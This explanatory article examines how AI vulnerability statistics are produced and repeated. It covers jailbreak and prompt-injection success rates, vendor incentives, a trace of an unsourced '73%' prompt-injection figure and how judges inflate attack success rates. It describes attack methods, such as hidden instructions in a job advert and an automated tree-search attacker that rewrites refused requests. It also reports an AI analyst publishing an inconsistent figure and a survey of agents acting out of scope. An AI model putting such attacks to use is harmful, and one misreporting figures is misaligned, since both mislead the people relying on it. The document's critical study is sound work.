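# AI vulnerability statistics: where the figures come from, how they change as they are repeated, and how to read them

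## What AI vulnerability statistics measure and who publishes them

AI vulnerability statistics measure how often attacks on AI systems succeed, how quickly they succeed, or how many systems share a weakness. Most concern large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and the applications companies build on them. Security firms, AI developers, academics, government institutes and volunteer groups produce the figures. Journalists, officials and other researchers repeat them, often without citing the study they came from.

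A reader may have met these three:

- Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, with success rates of 98 to 100%, according to *Security Stress Test* (2026) from the research non-profit FAR.AI. This is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that somebody judged successful.
- "73% of AI deployments have prompt injection flaws." This is a prevalence, the share of a population of systems that has a flaw.
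- "A jailbreak takes 42 seconds." This is a time to compromise, the time from the start of an attack to its first success.

None of these figures can be calculated from another. For example, if a fifth of all attacks succeed, every application may have a flaw, or a few badly built ones may account for all the successes.

### Basic terms

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer meant it to refuse. For example, the developer of a quiz app might train its model to withhold the answers until a child has guessed. A child who gets the answers without guessing, by typing that the quiz ended yesterday, has jailbroken the model.

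Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text in. For example, a customer gets a shop's support chatbot to talk like a pirate by telling it to drop its instructions. It is indirect when the text is in a web page, email or file that the system reads. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a list of risks from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, includes a mild case in which an employer takes the attacker's role. The employer puts an instruction in a job advert to spot applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction asks a language model to tailor a résumé to the advert, and the model follows the instruction.

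OWASP treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and notes that people often use the terms interchangeably, so a figure reported for one may include cases of the other.

The judge is whatever determines whether an attack worked: a person, a rule that searches the reply for certain words, or another model. Telemetry is data that a company's product records from its customers' systems. Provenance is the record that links a figure to the measurement behind it.

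A percentage is close to meaningless unless readers know what the testers counted, out of what total, who the testers were, and when and under what conditions they tested. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate the problem with a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survived for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survived for three, those figures would not show that the new treatment was better. The team finds that such mismatches are common when researchers compare jailbreak success rates.

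A successful attack is hard to define. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the criterion that testers care about from the judge that applies it, often badly. They add that a precise criterion can still be a silly one, such as counting a reply as unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes a single toxic remark from a universal jailbreak, a recipe that repeatedly gets harmful and accurate answers, though a study could record either as "a successful jailbreak".

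The choice of model and the unit of measurement matter as much. In July 2026, two months after its DeepSeek test, FAR.AI ran identical tests on four other models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and reported the results in dollars. Breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests.

### One test, three percentages

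Suppose a tester tries five requests that chatbots should refuse on each of four chatbots, repeating each request five times in separate, fresh sessions. That makes 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 sessions. The judge finds that the chatbot complied in 12 of them. Those 12 sessions cover 8 of the 20 chatbot-request pairs, and each chatbot complied at least once.

| What the tester counts | Result | A headline it would support |
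|---|---|---|
| Sessions that succeeded, out of all sessions | 12 of 100 = 12% | "Chatbots resist 88% of jailbreak attempts" |
| Pairings that succeeded at least once, out of all pairings | 8 of 20 = 40% | "Persistent attackers get two in five forbidden answers" |
| Chatbots that gave way at least once, out of all chatbots | 4 of 4 = 100% | "Every chatbot tested is vulnerable" |

All of these figures are true. A developer would be tempted to quote the 12%, and a firm that sells protection the 100%. A more lenient judge that also counts partial answers might raise the 12% to 25%, even if the chatbots wrote exactly the same responses.

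Zscaler, a cloud security company, found critical vulnerabilities in 100% of the AI systems it tested, according to its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026). This kind of figure rises with the number of attacks tried, so it is a weak guide to how good a system's defences are. Zscaler completed about 199,000 attacks in 25 or more corporate environments, which is roughly 8,000 attacks each if there were 25. Even if only one attack in a thousand worked, independently of the rest, an environment would have about one chance in 3,000 of showing no vulnerabilities. The attacks also tested for many problems that few people would call security holes, and the highest failure rates were for biased and off-topic replies. Zscaler does not define "critical" where it gives the 100% figure.

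### Who publishes the figures

A vendor report is a study from a company that sells protection against the risk it measures. Vendors can collect data from live systems that a university lab would struggle to access. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), for example, uses telemetry from Orca Security's platform across more than 1,200 organisations. But such telemetry covers only the vendor's customers, and organisations that buy a security product may differ from those that don't.

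Many vendors also attack systems themselves, and readers can easily confuse the results of these tests with telemetry. Zscaler's (2026) 100% result came from testing some 25 environments, but the method note at the end of the press release describes only telemetry, covering 989.3 billion transactions from about 9,000 organisations. A reader who relies on that note could think the 100% result applies to all 9,000. The trade site CIO Dive did report the number of environments tested.

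High figures help vendors sell their products. Sarig (2024), in *The State of Attacks on GenAI*, announced the 42-second average for Pillar Security on a page that calls real-time protection, which Pillar offers, "essential rather than optional". PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as having the leading attack success rate on models from every provider. This doesn't make the numbers false, but when a vendor's staff choose between two defensible ways of counting, the business has a reason to prefer the more alarming one. Readers may not realize that a figure came from a vendor. Woo's article also appeared on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, where a hurried reader might credit the alliance with the research.

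AI developers can see their own safeguards from the inside and the traffic through their services, but they have the opposite interest and gain from low figures because they want to release and sell their models. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers design evaluations "to confirm launch readiness rather than maximize failure discovery". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

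A developer can get a low but accurate jailbreak rate by testing only the kinds of request its model is best defended against. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that the same model can take experts much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Being wary of developers' interests doesn't protect a reader from the influence of security vendors' interests, though. *The Watchtower Imperative* supports its case against developers with a count from CrowdStrike, a security vendor, of more than ninety organisations where attackers injected malicious prompts in 2025.

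Academics usually describe their test conditions, so their figures tend to be the easiest to check. They mostly work with public interfaces and downloadable models and see little of real attacks. Researchers presenting a new attack have a reason to want a high attack success rate, while those presenting a new defence want a low one, and they have often built the test themselves. *AgentTrust* (2026), which presents a system for intercepting unsafe actions by AI agents, calls this problem "self-refereeing" and releases its scenarios and labels so that others can dispute them. Some research papers come from companies that sell AI products. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, work at Microsoft.

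Government institutes can work more closely with developers. The UK AI Security Institute has partnered with leading companies to test more than 30 systems since November 2023, and it found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the work. The institute acknowledges that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the answer may be wrong or of no use to a novice.

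The UK's AI Security Institute has some reason to find dangers, since that is its mission, and the government that oversees it has a reason to show progress. The institute compared two systems released six months apart, and experts needed 10 minutes to break one and over 7 hours to break the other. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. But the institute had written that basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still work on some very recent systems.

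OWASP, a non-profit that relies on a community of practitioners, mostly sees information that is already public. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes the latest OWASP report on AI agents as a catalogue of registered software flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports. OWASP's Top 10 list ranks risks but gives no rates. Prompt injection ranked first again in August 2026 despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

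OWASP's LLM Top 10 is still based mainly on a community vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP as finding that the vote and the new incident data "parted ways" in places. OWASP has no product to sell, but it has sponsors and wants an audience. SC Media's *OWASP unpacks GenAI security's biggest risks to LLMs* announces a partnership meant to extend OWASP's reach, and says that contributors include security engineers, who get more work as public concern grows.

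Statistics pages, which depend on visits and advertising, collect other people's figures and measure nothing themselves. AI for Orgs' *AI Security Threat Report* (2026) prints the 73% figure under a "High Confidence" label, a little below an advertisement. The page at stateofai.pages.dev is more careful and warns that Zscaler's customers are not a random sample, but its table lists 90% of systems as compromised "within 90 min of failure", whereas Zscaler wrote that 90% of systems failed within 90 minutes of testing.

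### The precedent of cybercrime surveys

Some figures come from surveys rather than tests or telemetry. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on one such survey by the analyst firm EMA. *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues* (Hale, 2026) reported that four in five organisations had experienced an AI security "incident or vulnerability", a category that counts a company that suffered an attack the same as one that found a flaw and fixed it.

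Security surveys have a poor record. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, examined the surveys behind estimates of cybercrime losses and concluded that "no faith whatever can be placed in their findings". Their main argument is that a single answer can greatly inflate an estimate. When a survey samples 1,000 people from a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

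Underreported losses cannot make up for it, because a reported loss can't be less than zero. Someone who lost $200 and reports nothing lowers the total by only $40 million, and it would take 250 such people to cancel the one large claim. Something similar happened in a 2006 US Federal Trade Commission survey of about 5,000 people on identity theft. The researchers discarded two implausible answers that would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the estimate.

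The problem is worse when few people have been victims. If 2% of people have been, a survey of 1,000 has only about 20 useful answers. If losses are spread as unevenly as American wealth, one person accounts for about half of the estimate. The "sex" in the title refers to surveys in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. In a closed population the two averages have to match, and most of the gap comes from a few men who report very large numbers.

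This applies to some types of AI figures more than others. It applies fully to averages and totals, including the average cost of $5.72 million per breach that AI for Orgs prints. It affects the share of respondents less, since one false answer among 1,000 moves a share by a tenth of a percentage point. Shares are distorted more by differences in who replies, a problem Florêncio and Herley also worked through. Suppose 100 firms in 1,000 have had an AI incident, and half of those answer the survey, but only a tenth of the other 900 do. The survey then gets replies from 50 victims and 90 others, which gives an incident rate of 36% when the true rate is 10%.

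Florêncio and Herley quote the security author Adam Shostack's criticism of such surveys. Shostack welcomed their paper in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Sex, Lies & Cybercrime Surveys* (2011) but argued for a small exception for some kinds of survey. Florêncio and Herley's rules allow little exception. They give no weight to a survey that does not disclose its method, and they discard any estimate of losses reported without the median or some other measure of how much a few large answers raise the average.

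## Tracing a figure to its source: the claim that 73% of AI deployments have prompt injection flaws

Florêncio and Herley's rules assume that the reader has the survey's own report. Someone who meets "73% of AI deployments have prompt injection flaws" in an article usually has one sentence and the name of an organisation, so the first job is to find out whether there is a study at all. The steps are:

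1. Copy the sentence exactly, with its publisher and date. Unusual phrases are better search terms than the number.
2. List every organisation or study that anyone credits with the figure.
3. Open each of them and search the whole document, not just the summary. Try the number in words too, and the thing supposedly measured ("audit", in this case).
4. Put the pages in order of publication. A report can't be the origin of a figure that was already in use before the report came out.
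5. Look for older versions in a web archive, since publishers often edit pages without notice.
6. Stop on reaching a document that describes the measurement, or when the named sources are exhausted and new pages only repeat credits already on the list.

### The sentence and its credits

The most detailed version is in *Prompt injection explained*, an undated guide from the security vendor Vectra AI. It says that prompt injection "now appears in over 73% of production AI deployments assessed during security ...", and it credits OWASP. ("Production" means in real use.) The claim covers only audited deployments, and the guide doesn't give the number of audits, the auditor's name or a date.

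Two others also credit OWASP. Prem AI's *Prompt Injection Attacks in 2025* repeats the sentence almost word for word but drops "over". Hive Security, a security blog, says OWASP reported that 73% of the deployments assessed in 2025 "had exploitable prompt injection vulnerabilities". In March 2026, *The 73% Problem*, by Tiamat, an AI system that its developer presents as a security analyst, credited OWASP's 2026 list instead. It left out the audits and said that 73% of all production systems "are vulnerable".

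Other writers credit Cisco, which makes network equipment and sells security products. Elad (2026) writes in *Prompt Injection Statistics 2026*, a page in the online outlet SQ Magazine, that Cisco's *State of AI Security 2026* found the weakness in 73% of audited deployments. Wondrasek (2026) also credits Cisco in *The 50 Percent Success Rate*, written for the software firm SoftwareSeni. AI for Orgs does too, in a box whose general source line names OWASP.

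The remaining two sources are each credited once. Cankurt's *AI Security Statistics 2026* credits SQ Magazine. Orchestrator Dev's blog post *The Hidden Attack Surface* credits research by HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI models.

The 73% figure has therefore been attributed to five different sources: two editions of OWASP's list, Cisco, SQ Magazine and HiddenLayer. People who repeat a figure from a well-known study may get its details wrong, but they tend to agree on whose study it was.

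### Opening the named sources

OWASP is the easiest to check because its entry on prompt injection is a public web page. A copy from 23 June 2026 contains definitions, seven protective measures, nine example attacks and a reading list. It doesn't contain the 73% figure or any other percentage, although Hive Security lists the page among its sources.

This doesn't rule OWASP out as the source. The page covers only one entry, and the number could be in an introduction or a note in the PDF of the full list. OWASP could also have edited the page before June. A stronger reason for doubt is that OWASP ranks risks largely by asking practitioners, so a programme of audits on live systems would be a departure from its usual work.

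Tiamat can't have taken the figure from OWASP's published 2026 list, because it cited the list five months before publication, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to 4 August. Tiamat may have meant a different document. OWASP also has a Top 10 for "agentic" applications, meaning AI systems that take actions such as sending email, and the 2026 edition of that list came out in December 2025, according to Vectra AI. Ruling out OWASP completely would require searching that list too.

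Cisco's *The State of AI Security* (2026) exists, but its page on the company's website doesn't include the 73% figure. Cisco's longer blog post summarising the report gives two survey results: 83% of organisations had planned to deploy AI agents, and 29% felt ready to do so securely. The post doesn't mention 73% or an audit of live deployments. Help Net Security's trade press account, *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, repeats the 29% figure. It also reports a success rate of up to 92% for attacks spread over several messages against eight models, which doesn't measure how many deployments have flaws.

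If Cisco had audited live systems and found the same flaw in nearly three quarters of them, it would be strange to leave that out of the summary. But the omission doesn't settle the question, because the full report could still include the number, perhaps credited to someone else.

SQ Magazine does not appear to have measured anything itself. Elad first gives the figure without a source and later attributes it to Cisco. The references at the end of the page list six publishers' names without titles, and two of the names are for the same data company. According to a note below the article, an editor fact-checked it.

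Cankurt, who runs the security site AppSec Santa, promises to leave out any statistic that can't be traced to a primary source, but credits the 73% to SQ Magazine, which is not a primary source for it. Other work on the page is careful. In an audit of 33 servers that connect AI systems to outside tools, Cankurt reviewed the automated alerts by hand and reported that about 78% were false alarms. Cankurt also invites readers to cite AppSec Santa for anything on the page. Anyone who does so in good faith for the 73% will add a sixth name to the list of credits.

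HiddenLayer is a weak lead. Orchestrator Dev gives the title "State of AI Security 2025" and the address of HiddenLayer's general research page. The post also uses 73% for several different things:

- the share of AI agents on which one particular attack worked
- the share of production deployments with exploitable vulnerabilities of any kind
- the share of production systems open to prompt injection

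Three separate measurements rarely produce the same whole number. For the specific attack, the post cites a report whose vulnerability ID is a placeholder, with Xs in place of digits.

HiddenLayer published a similar figure. Cankurt quotes its 2025 survey finding that 74% of IT leaders said they had definitely had an AI-related breach in the past year. To turn this into the claim that 73% of AI deployments have prompt injection flaws, someone would have had to get both the number and what it measures wrong.

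### Putting the pages in order

Dates can rule out a source even when the source itself is hard to get. Orchestrator Dev's post, which uses the figure, is dated 10 January 2026. Cisco's report came out about six weeks later, since Intelligibberish's *The Agentic AI Security Crisis* (2026), dated 26 February, describes it as released that week. The figure therefore cannot have originated in that report. If it does appear there, the next question is where Cisco got it.

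This argument holds only if the January date is right. A blogger can add a paragraph to an old post without changing the date, so an archived copy from January or early February would be better evidence than the date on the page.

Undated pages often contain clues to their age. Vectra AI's guide and Prem AI's article both quote Cisco's 2026 report, so their current text is no older than late February, even though Prem AI's title says 2025. Hive Security's post includes an invented log entry dated 21 April 2026, which suggests the post dates from around then.

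| Date | Who published it | Wording | Credit given | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2026 | Orchestrator Dev | deployments "contain exploitable vulnerabilities" | HiddenLayer | Only a general web address; the 2025 report is still a lead |
| Late February 2026 or later | Vectra AI | "appears in over 73%" of audited deployments | OWASP | Not on OWASP's prompt injection page |
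| Late February 2026 or later | Prem AI | "appears in 73%" of audited deployments | OWASP | Not on OWASP's prompt injection page |
| First quarter of 2026 | AI for Orgs | deployments "vulnerable" | Cisco | Figure in use before the report; not in Cisco's summary |
| March 2026 | Tiamat | systems "are vulnerable" | OWASP's 2026 list | List not published until August |
| 26 March 2026 | Elad | "weaknesses in 73%" of audited deployments | Cisco | Figure in use before the report; not in Cisco's summary |
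| Late March 2026 or later | Cankurt | audited systems "showed exposure" | SQ Magazine | A statistics page, which credits Cisco |
| About April 2026 | Hive Security | deployments "had exploitable" flaws | OWASP | Not on the OWASP page it lists |
| 27 May 2026 | Wondrasek | "weaknesses in 73%" of audited deployments | Cisco | Figure in use before the report; not in Cisco's summary |

The list looks longer in a search engine than it is because two of the texts appear twice. The blogging site Hashnode has a second copy of Tiamat's post, and Prem AI's article is online at two addresses.

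The layout of Vectra AI's guide may explain how the credit moved from OWASP to Cisco. The sentence with the 73% ends one paragraph and the next begins with Cisco's survey results, so a writer taking notes in a hurry could easily attach Cisco's name to all three numbers. Nothing proves that this happened, and since the guide has no date, it may be later than some of the pages that credit Cisco.

### The same sentence without the number

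A search for "assessed during security audits" finds a page that a search for 73% would miss. Obsidian Security, another vendor, says in its guide *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* that prompt injection tops OWASP's 2025 list, "appearing consistently across production AI deployments assessed during security audits". The last seven words are identical to Vectra AI's. Two people are unlikely to have written that phrase independently, so either one company copied the other or both copied a third text.

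Obsidian Security's sentence may once have included the 73% and an editor removed it, or it may never have had a number and someone added one while copying it. The guide does look older than the others, since it describes 2025 as the present and includes a sample log entry dated March 2025. But the copies from April and October 2026 both read "consistently", and by April the 73% had been in circulation for three months, so they can't show which version came first. Only an archived copy from 2025 could. Without one, there isn't enough evidence to say that Obsidian Security removed the number.

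The word "over" in Vectra AI's version is another possible clue, because it would suit a result such as 73.2%. Elad's page has exactly that number, as the share of attacks that succeeded in a controlled study before researchers added defences, which cut the share to 8.7%. Someone could have misread this attack success rate as the share of deployments with the flaw. However, Elad's page contains more than a hundred percentages, and almost any figure would be close to one of them, so the match is a good reason to read the study but not evidence that the 73% came from it.

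### What the stronger wordings add

Vectra AI's "appears in" is vague about what the auditors saw. It could mean that they broke into the systems, or only that the systems passed outside text to a language model, as nearly all such systems do. Hive Security's "had exploitable" implies that an attack would have worked, and Hive Security also dates the audits to 2025. Tiamat's "are vulnerable" is in the present tense and covers every production system, audited or not.

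Leaving out that the figure comes from audits changes its meaning the most. Suppose that 1,000 companies run an AI application, 100 of them pay for an audit, and the auditors find the flaw in 73. Based on the audits alone, the share of all 1,000 companies with the flaw could be anywhere from 7.3%, if no unaudited company has it, to 97.3%, if all 900 do. The claim that "73% of production systems are vulnerable" assumes that the audited companies resemble the rest, but companies that pay for an AI security audit may be unusually careful or unusually worried.

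The dates don't show that the claim grew steadily stronger as it was repeated. Orchestrator Dev used "exploitable" and "are vulnerable" in January, before any dated use of the milder wording. The milder version may still be the original, or it may be a later writer's attempt to sound more careful.

The 73% figure in Tiamat's post doesn't match the post's own data. Tiamat reports testing 287 deployments that had some defence in place, and presents a table of how many could be bypassed as the 73% problem "visualized". But the table's rows add up to 242 vulnerable deployments, or 84%. Elsewhere, the post gives 73% as the share of enterprises that deploy weak defences, and later as the share of defences that don't work.

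### The companion figure: 34.7% have defences

Vectra AI, Prem AI and Hive Security all follow the 73% figure with the claim that only 34.7% of organisations have deployed dedicated defences against prompt injection. None of them credits this second figure to anyone. Vectra AI's guide puts it straight after two Cisco survey results, so a quick reader would assume it also came from Cisco.

This figure does have a traceable source. VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay* reports it from the technology news site's own survey of 100 technical decision-makers. The article covers a statement OpenAI made in December 2025, which fits the later dates of the other pages. Those pages don't name VentureBeat, so the connection is an inference, but it is much safer than the guess about 73.2% because the number matches to the decimal and measures the same quantity.

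The 34.7% figure cannot come from exactly 100 equally weighted answers, because each answer would count for one percentage point. It could be 34 out of 98 or 35 out of 101, so perhaps a few people skipped the question or VentureBeat rounded the size of the survey. Weighting the answers could also produce a decimal. A random sample of about 100 people would have a margin of error of roughly nine points, which puts the share between 25% and 44%. If VentureBeat didn't choose its respondents at random, the uncertainty is larger and harder to calculate.

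The other 65.3% of respondents "either haven't purchased these tools or couldn't confirm they have", according to VentureBeat. So this group includes people who didn't know, and it may also include companies that built their own protections instead of buying them. TechVerda's *OpenAI Confirms Prompt Injection Is Permanent* credits VentureBeat correctly but describes the whole group as organisations that run AI without dedicated defences, and its headline describes them as "flying blind". Hive Security makes a smaller change by saying that 34.7% had deployed "any" dedicated defences.

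Tiamat says 67% of enterprise teams report having defences, nearly twice the other figure, and also gives no source.

### Repetition counted as confirmation

Wondrasek starts from a sound principle, that a single statistic from one source is weak and independent corroboration would strengthen it. The statistic in question is that attackers who make several attempts get past safeguards 50% of the time. Wondrasek is careful with it, and warns that Vectra AI took the number from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and didn't measure it. The corroboration then comes from three more figures:

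- Siemba, a security testing firm, found directly exploitable flaws in one in three applications that use AI.
- Academic researchers with an attack method called HouYi found 86% of 36 applications vulnerable, which is 31 of them.
- Cisco found weaknesses in 73% of audited deployments.

"Different methods, same conclusion," Wondrasek writes, and describes the Cisco figure as an independent security audit.

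The Cisco figure probably came from Elad's page in SQ Magazine, which reported "prompt injection weaknesses in 73% of audited production AI deployments". Wondrasek's article uses exactly the same phrase. It also contains other numbers from Elad's page, including the claims that indirect injection makes up over 55% of attacks and succeeds 20 to 30% more often. The same numbers appear in SoftwareSeni's *Prompt injection in production*, which also repeats the 73% and adds that it holds regardless of model type. The "independent security audit" therefore seems to be based on a statistics page that used the word "audited".

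When copies of an old manuscript share an odd phrase or a mistake, editors treat them as derived from one earlier text and count them as a single source. Here the shared oddities are the seven words about security audits, the pairing of 73% with 34.7%, and the crediting of Cisco for a figure that predates its report.

Counting copies of one study as separate studies makes a figure look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a reader thinks any one study of this kind has a one in five chance of being badly wrong. If four independent studies agree, the chance that all four are badly wrong is 1 in 625, but if four pages copied one study, the chance is still one in five. The 73% figure deserves less trust than that, because nobody has produced the study behind it.

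Without the 73%, Wondrasek has three figures left, and they don't agree with one another either. The 50% measures attackers' success over repeated attempts, so it can't confirm a share of applications. The other two are shares of applications, but Siemba's one in three is far from the HouYi researchers' 86%. Both figures may be right, since Siemba and the researchers tested different applications in different ways. Together they show only that some applications are vulnerable.

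### When to stop, and what a failed trace shows

A few documents could still change what this trace found about the 73% figure: the full PDF of OWASP's 2025 list, its December 2025 list for AI agents, HiddenLayer's 2025 report, and a copy of Obsidian Security's guide from 2025. Cisco's full report is also worth searching, but only to see whom Cisco credits if the figure is there. After that, asking Vectra AI by email which audits it meant would be more useful than another search, which will mostly find more copies of the claim.

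How much of this is worth doing depends on how the figure will be used. A company deciding whether to test its own chatbot for prompt injection can skip tracing the figure, because it should run the test whether the true share is 30% or 90%. An official who wants to put the number in a policy document, or a manager using it to justify a budget, has a reason to go through the whole list.

No original measurement has yet turned up for the 73% figure, so it is unsupported, though the true share could well be that high or higher. The HouYi researchers found prompt injection flaws in 86% of the small set of applications they tested, but any such share depends on what the tester counts as a flaw.

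The failed trace counts slightly against the claim. A company that had audited enough live systems to support the figure would have good reason to publish it under its own name, and writers who had seen the report would probably link to it. Instead, the writers who repeat the figure name organisations whose most accessible pages don't contain it. But audits are often confidential, and a speaker could have given the number at a conference that left no transcript, so saying that the figure was invented would also require evidence.

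The number also has little practical use. It has no date, so readers can't tell whether it describes systems built on models that developers have since replaced. The flaw isn't defined, so a second team can't repeat the audit and get a comparable result. Even a large, careful new study that found 50% would therefore neither refute the 73% nor show that security had improved.

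## How jailbreak success rates are calculated

Unlike the 73% figure, an attack success rate often comes from a published study that anyone can open. The harder job is to work out what the testers measured. They normally go through five steps:

1. Choose harmful requests that the model should refuse.
2. Apply an attack to each request, for example by rewording it or setting it inside a story.
3. Send the altered requests to the model and collect its replies.
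4. Have a judge decide which replies count as successes.
5. Combine the judge's verdicts into a percentage.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) applied these steps to three of Anthropic's Claude models. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, began with 7,826 requests in ten categories of harm and used an uncensored language model to generate the attacks. In the strongest attack, a tree search, this model wrote several versions of a request, kept those that came closest to working and rewrote them, for up to three rounds. A fast scoring model picked out the replies that looked like successes. Five more models then judged those replies, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed that it was one. The attack succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 667 of the 7,826 requests, or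 8.5%.

Other attacks succeeded much less often against the same model. A single persuasive rewording worked on 3.0% of requests, and fixed tricks such as encoding the request worked in 0.17% of attempts. A figure quoted as "the jailbreak rate of Opus 4.8" is incomplete without the name of the attack that produced it.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's skill. On the two attacks that all three models faced, the rate was 8.2% for Fable 5.1 and 2.7% for the older Fable 5. Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later, using a newer model as the attacker, and warns that the comparison is between pairs of attacker and target. A better attacker may account for some of the difference, so a journalist who wrote that the newer model is three times as easy to jailbreak could be overstating it.

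Chouldechova and colleagues describe several other ways such comparisons go wrong. Their arithmetic holds for any model, but their success rates should not be applied to current systems because they ran their experiments on versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

### Choosing the requests

A success rate describes how a model handles one particular list of requests. If the list includes requests that a model has no reason to refuse, the rate will be too high, because the model would answer those requests without a jailbreak.

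Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a large jailbreak comparison by Chu and colleagues. The comparison used 160 requests written by Chu and colleagues, ten for each of 16 categories that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall and 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. The "adult content" category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps and one asking how adult websites charge subscribers.

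The "political activities" category produced a striking result. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly prohibited political activities. Chouldechova's team compared the ten requests with the policy that was probably in force at the time, which banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific groups of people. Their verdicts were:

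- One request would clearly break the policy if the model complied. It asked how to target undecided voters with political messages written by AI.
- Seven were borderline.
- Two clearly didn't break it.

Most of the ten prompts began with "Can you" or "Could you", so a model could answer them as questions about its abilities. One was a request for campaign materials based on the interests of different groups, with no mention of politics. In a reply that Chu and colleagues published as an example, Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request and asked for more details.

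Llama 3 refused the request about undecided voters and gave some kind of answer to the other nine. A judge that treated every answer as a success would therefore record a 90% jailbreak success rate in this category, even though Llama 3 refused the only request that clearly broke the rules.

The team's verdicts are debatable. OpenAI's policy also banned "facilitating" political campaigning, and a strict reader could say that general advice on building a lobbying tool does that. Counting all seven borderline requests as violations would bring the total to eight out of ten and make the list much better. But a rate that depends on how someone reads "facilitate" can't show that a model ignores its developer's policy four times out of five.

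Comparisons between categories have another weakness, because nobody adjusts the requests to be equally hard to get past a model. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If a model fails more often on fraud than on hate speech, the fraud requests may have been milder. The comparison would make sense if the testers had drawn both sets from real users' requests, since the rates would then describe how the model behaves in use.

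The mix of requests also affects the overall average. Franco's subcategories contain between 28 and 599 requests, so the largest has about twenty times the weight of the smallest. The persuasive rewording worked against Fable 5.1 on 7.6% of all requests but on 45.6% of those about psychological manipulation. A tester who included more requests about psychological manipulation would get a higher overall rate from the same model.

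### Judging the replies

Early jailbreak research often used lenient judges. Some searched the reply for refusal phrases and counted a success if they found none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) found that existing automated judges rated jailbreaks as much more effective than human graders did. The paper's own judge, StrongREJECT, scores how much useful, specific information a reply contains. The paper also found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable, so it might agree to help and then give a useless answer.

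Better judges still make mistakes, and their effect on the success rate is easy to calculate. The calculation uses three quantities:

- *a* is the true success rate, the share of replies that really are successes.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes.

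The judge correctly counts TPR × *a* of all replies as successes. The remaining 1 − *a* are failures, and it wrongly counts FPR × (1 − *a*) as successes. Adding the two gives the rate that the tester should expect to report:

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two imaginary systems, each with a true success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each system, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Those numbers are enough to work out the judge's errors. For 1,000 replies from each system, they are:

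| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 500 | 500 |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 380 (76%) | 450 (90%) |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 80 (16%) | 150 (30%) |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks less safe only because the judge more readily counts its replies as successful jailbreaks. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each system, would not reveal this. Readers need the judge's false positive and false negative rates for each system, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that jailbreak studies rarely report them.

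False positives inflate the success rate most when a model is well defended. Suppose that 1% of attacks truly succeed, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also labels 5% of failures as successes. The expected reported rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or nearly 6%, and about five in six of the reported successes are false positives.

Real judges do treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely did so with other models. In the same work, Claude Haiku looked safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, with success rates of 24% and 40%, but less safe under a judge based on ChatGPT, with rates of 64% and 36%.

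Franco's test shows that current models also disagree when they act as judges. Five judges assessed the same 6,840 apparent successes. GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% of them as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%, with the other three in between. The four judges other than Gemini agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of the replies. Gemini may still be right, since the other four could all be applying too broad a standard of harm.

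The fast scoring model was far more lenient than the panel in some tests. In one attack, the attacker model read each refusal from Opus 4.8 and rewrote its request in response. The panel confirmed 333 successes out of 4,346 attempts, or 7.7%. Those were only 15.5% of the successes the scoring model had flagged, which implies it flagged about 2,150. The scoring model alone would have given a success rate of about 49%.

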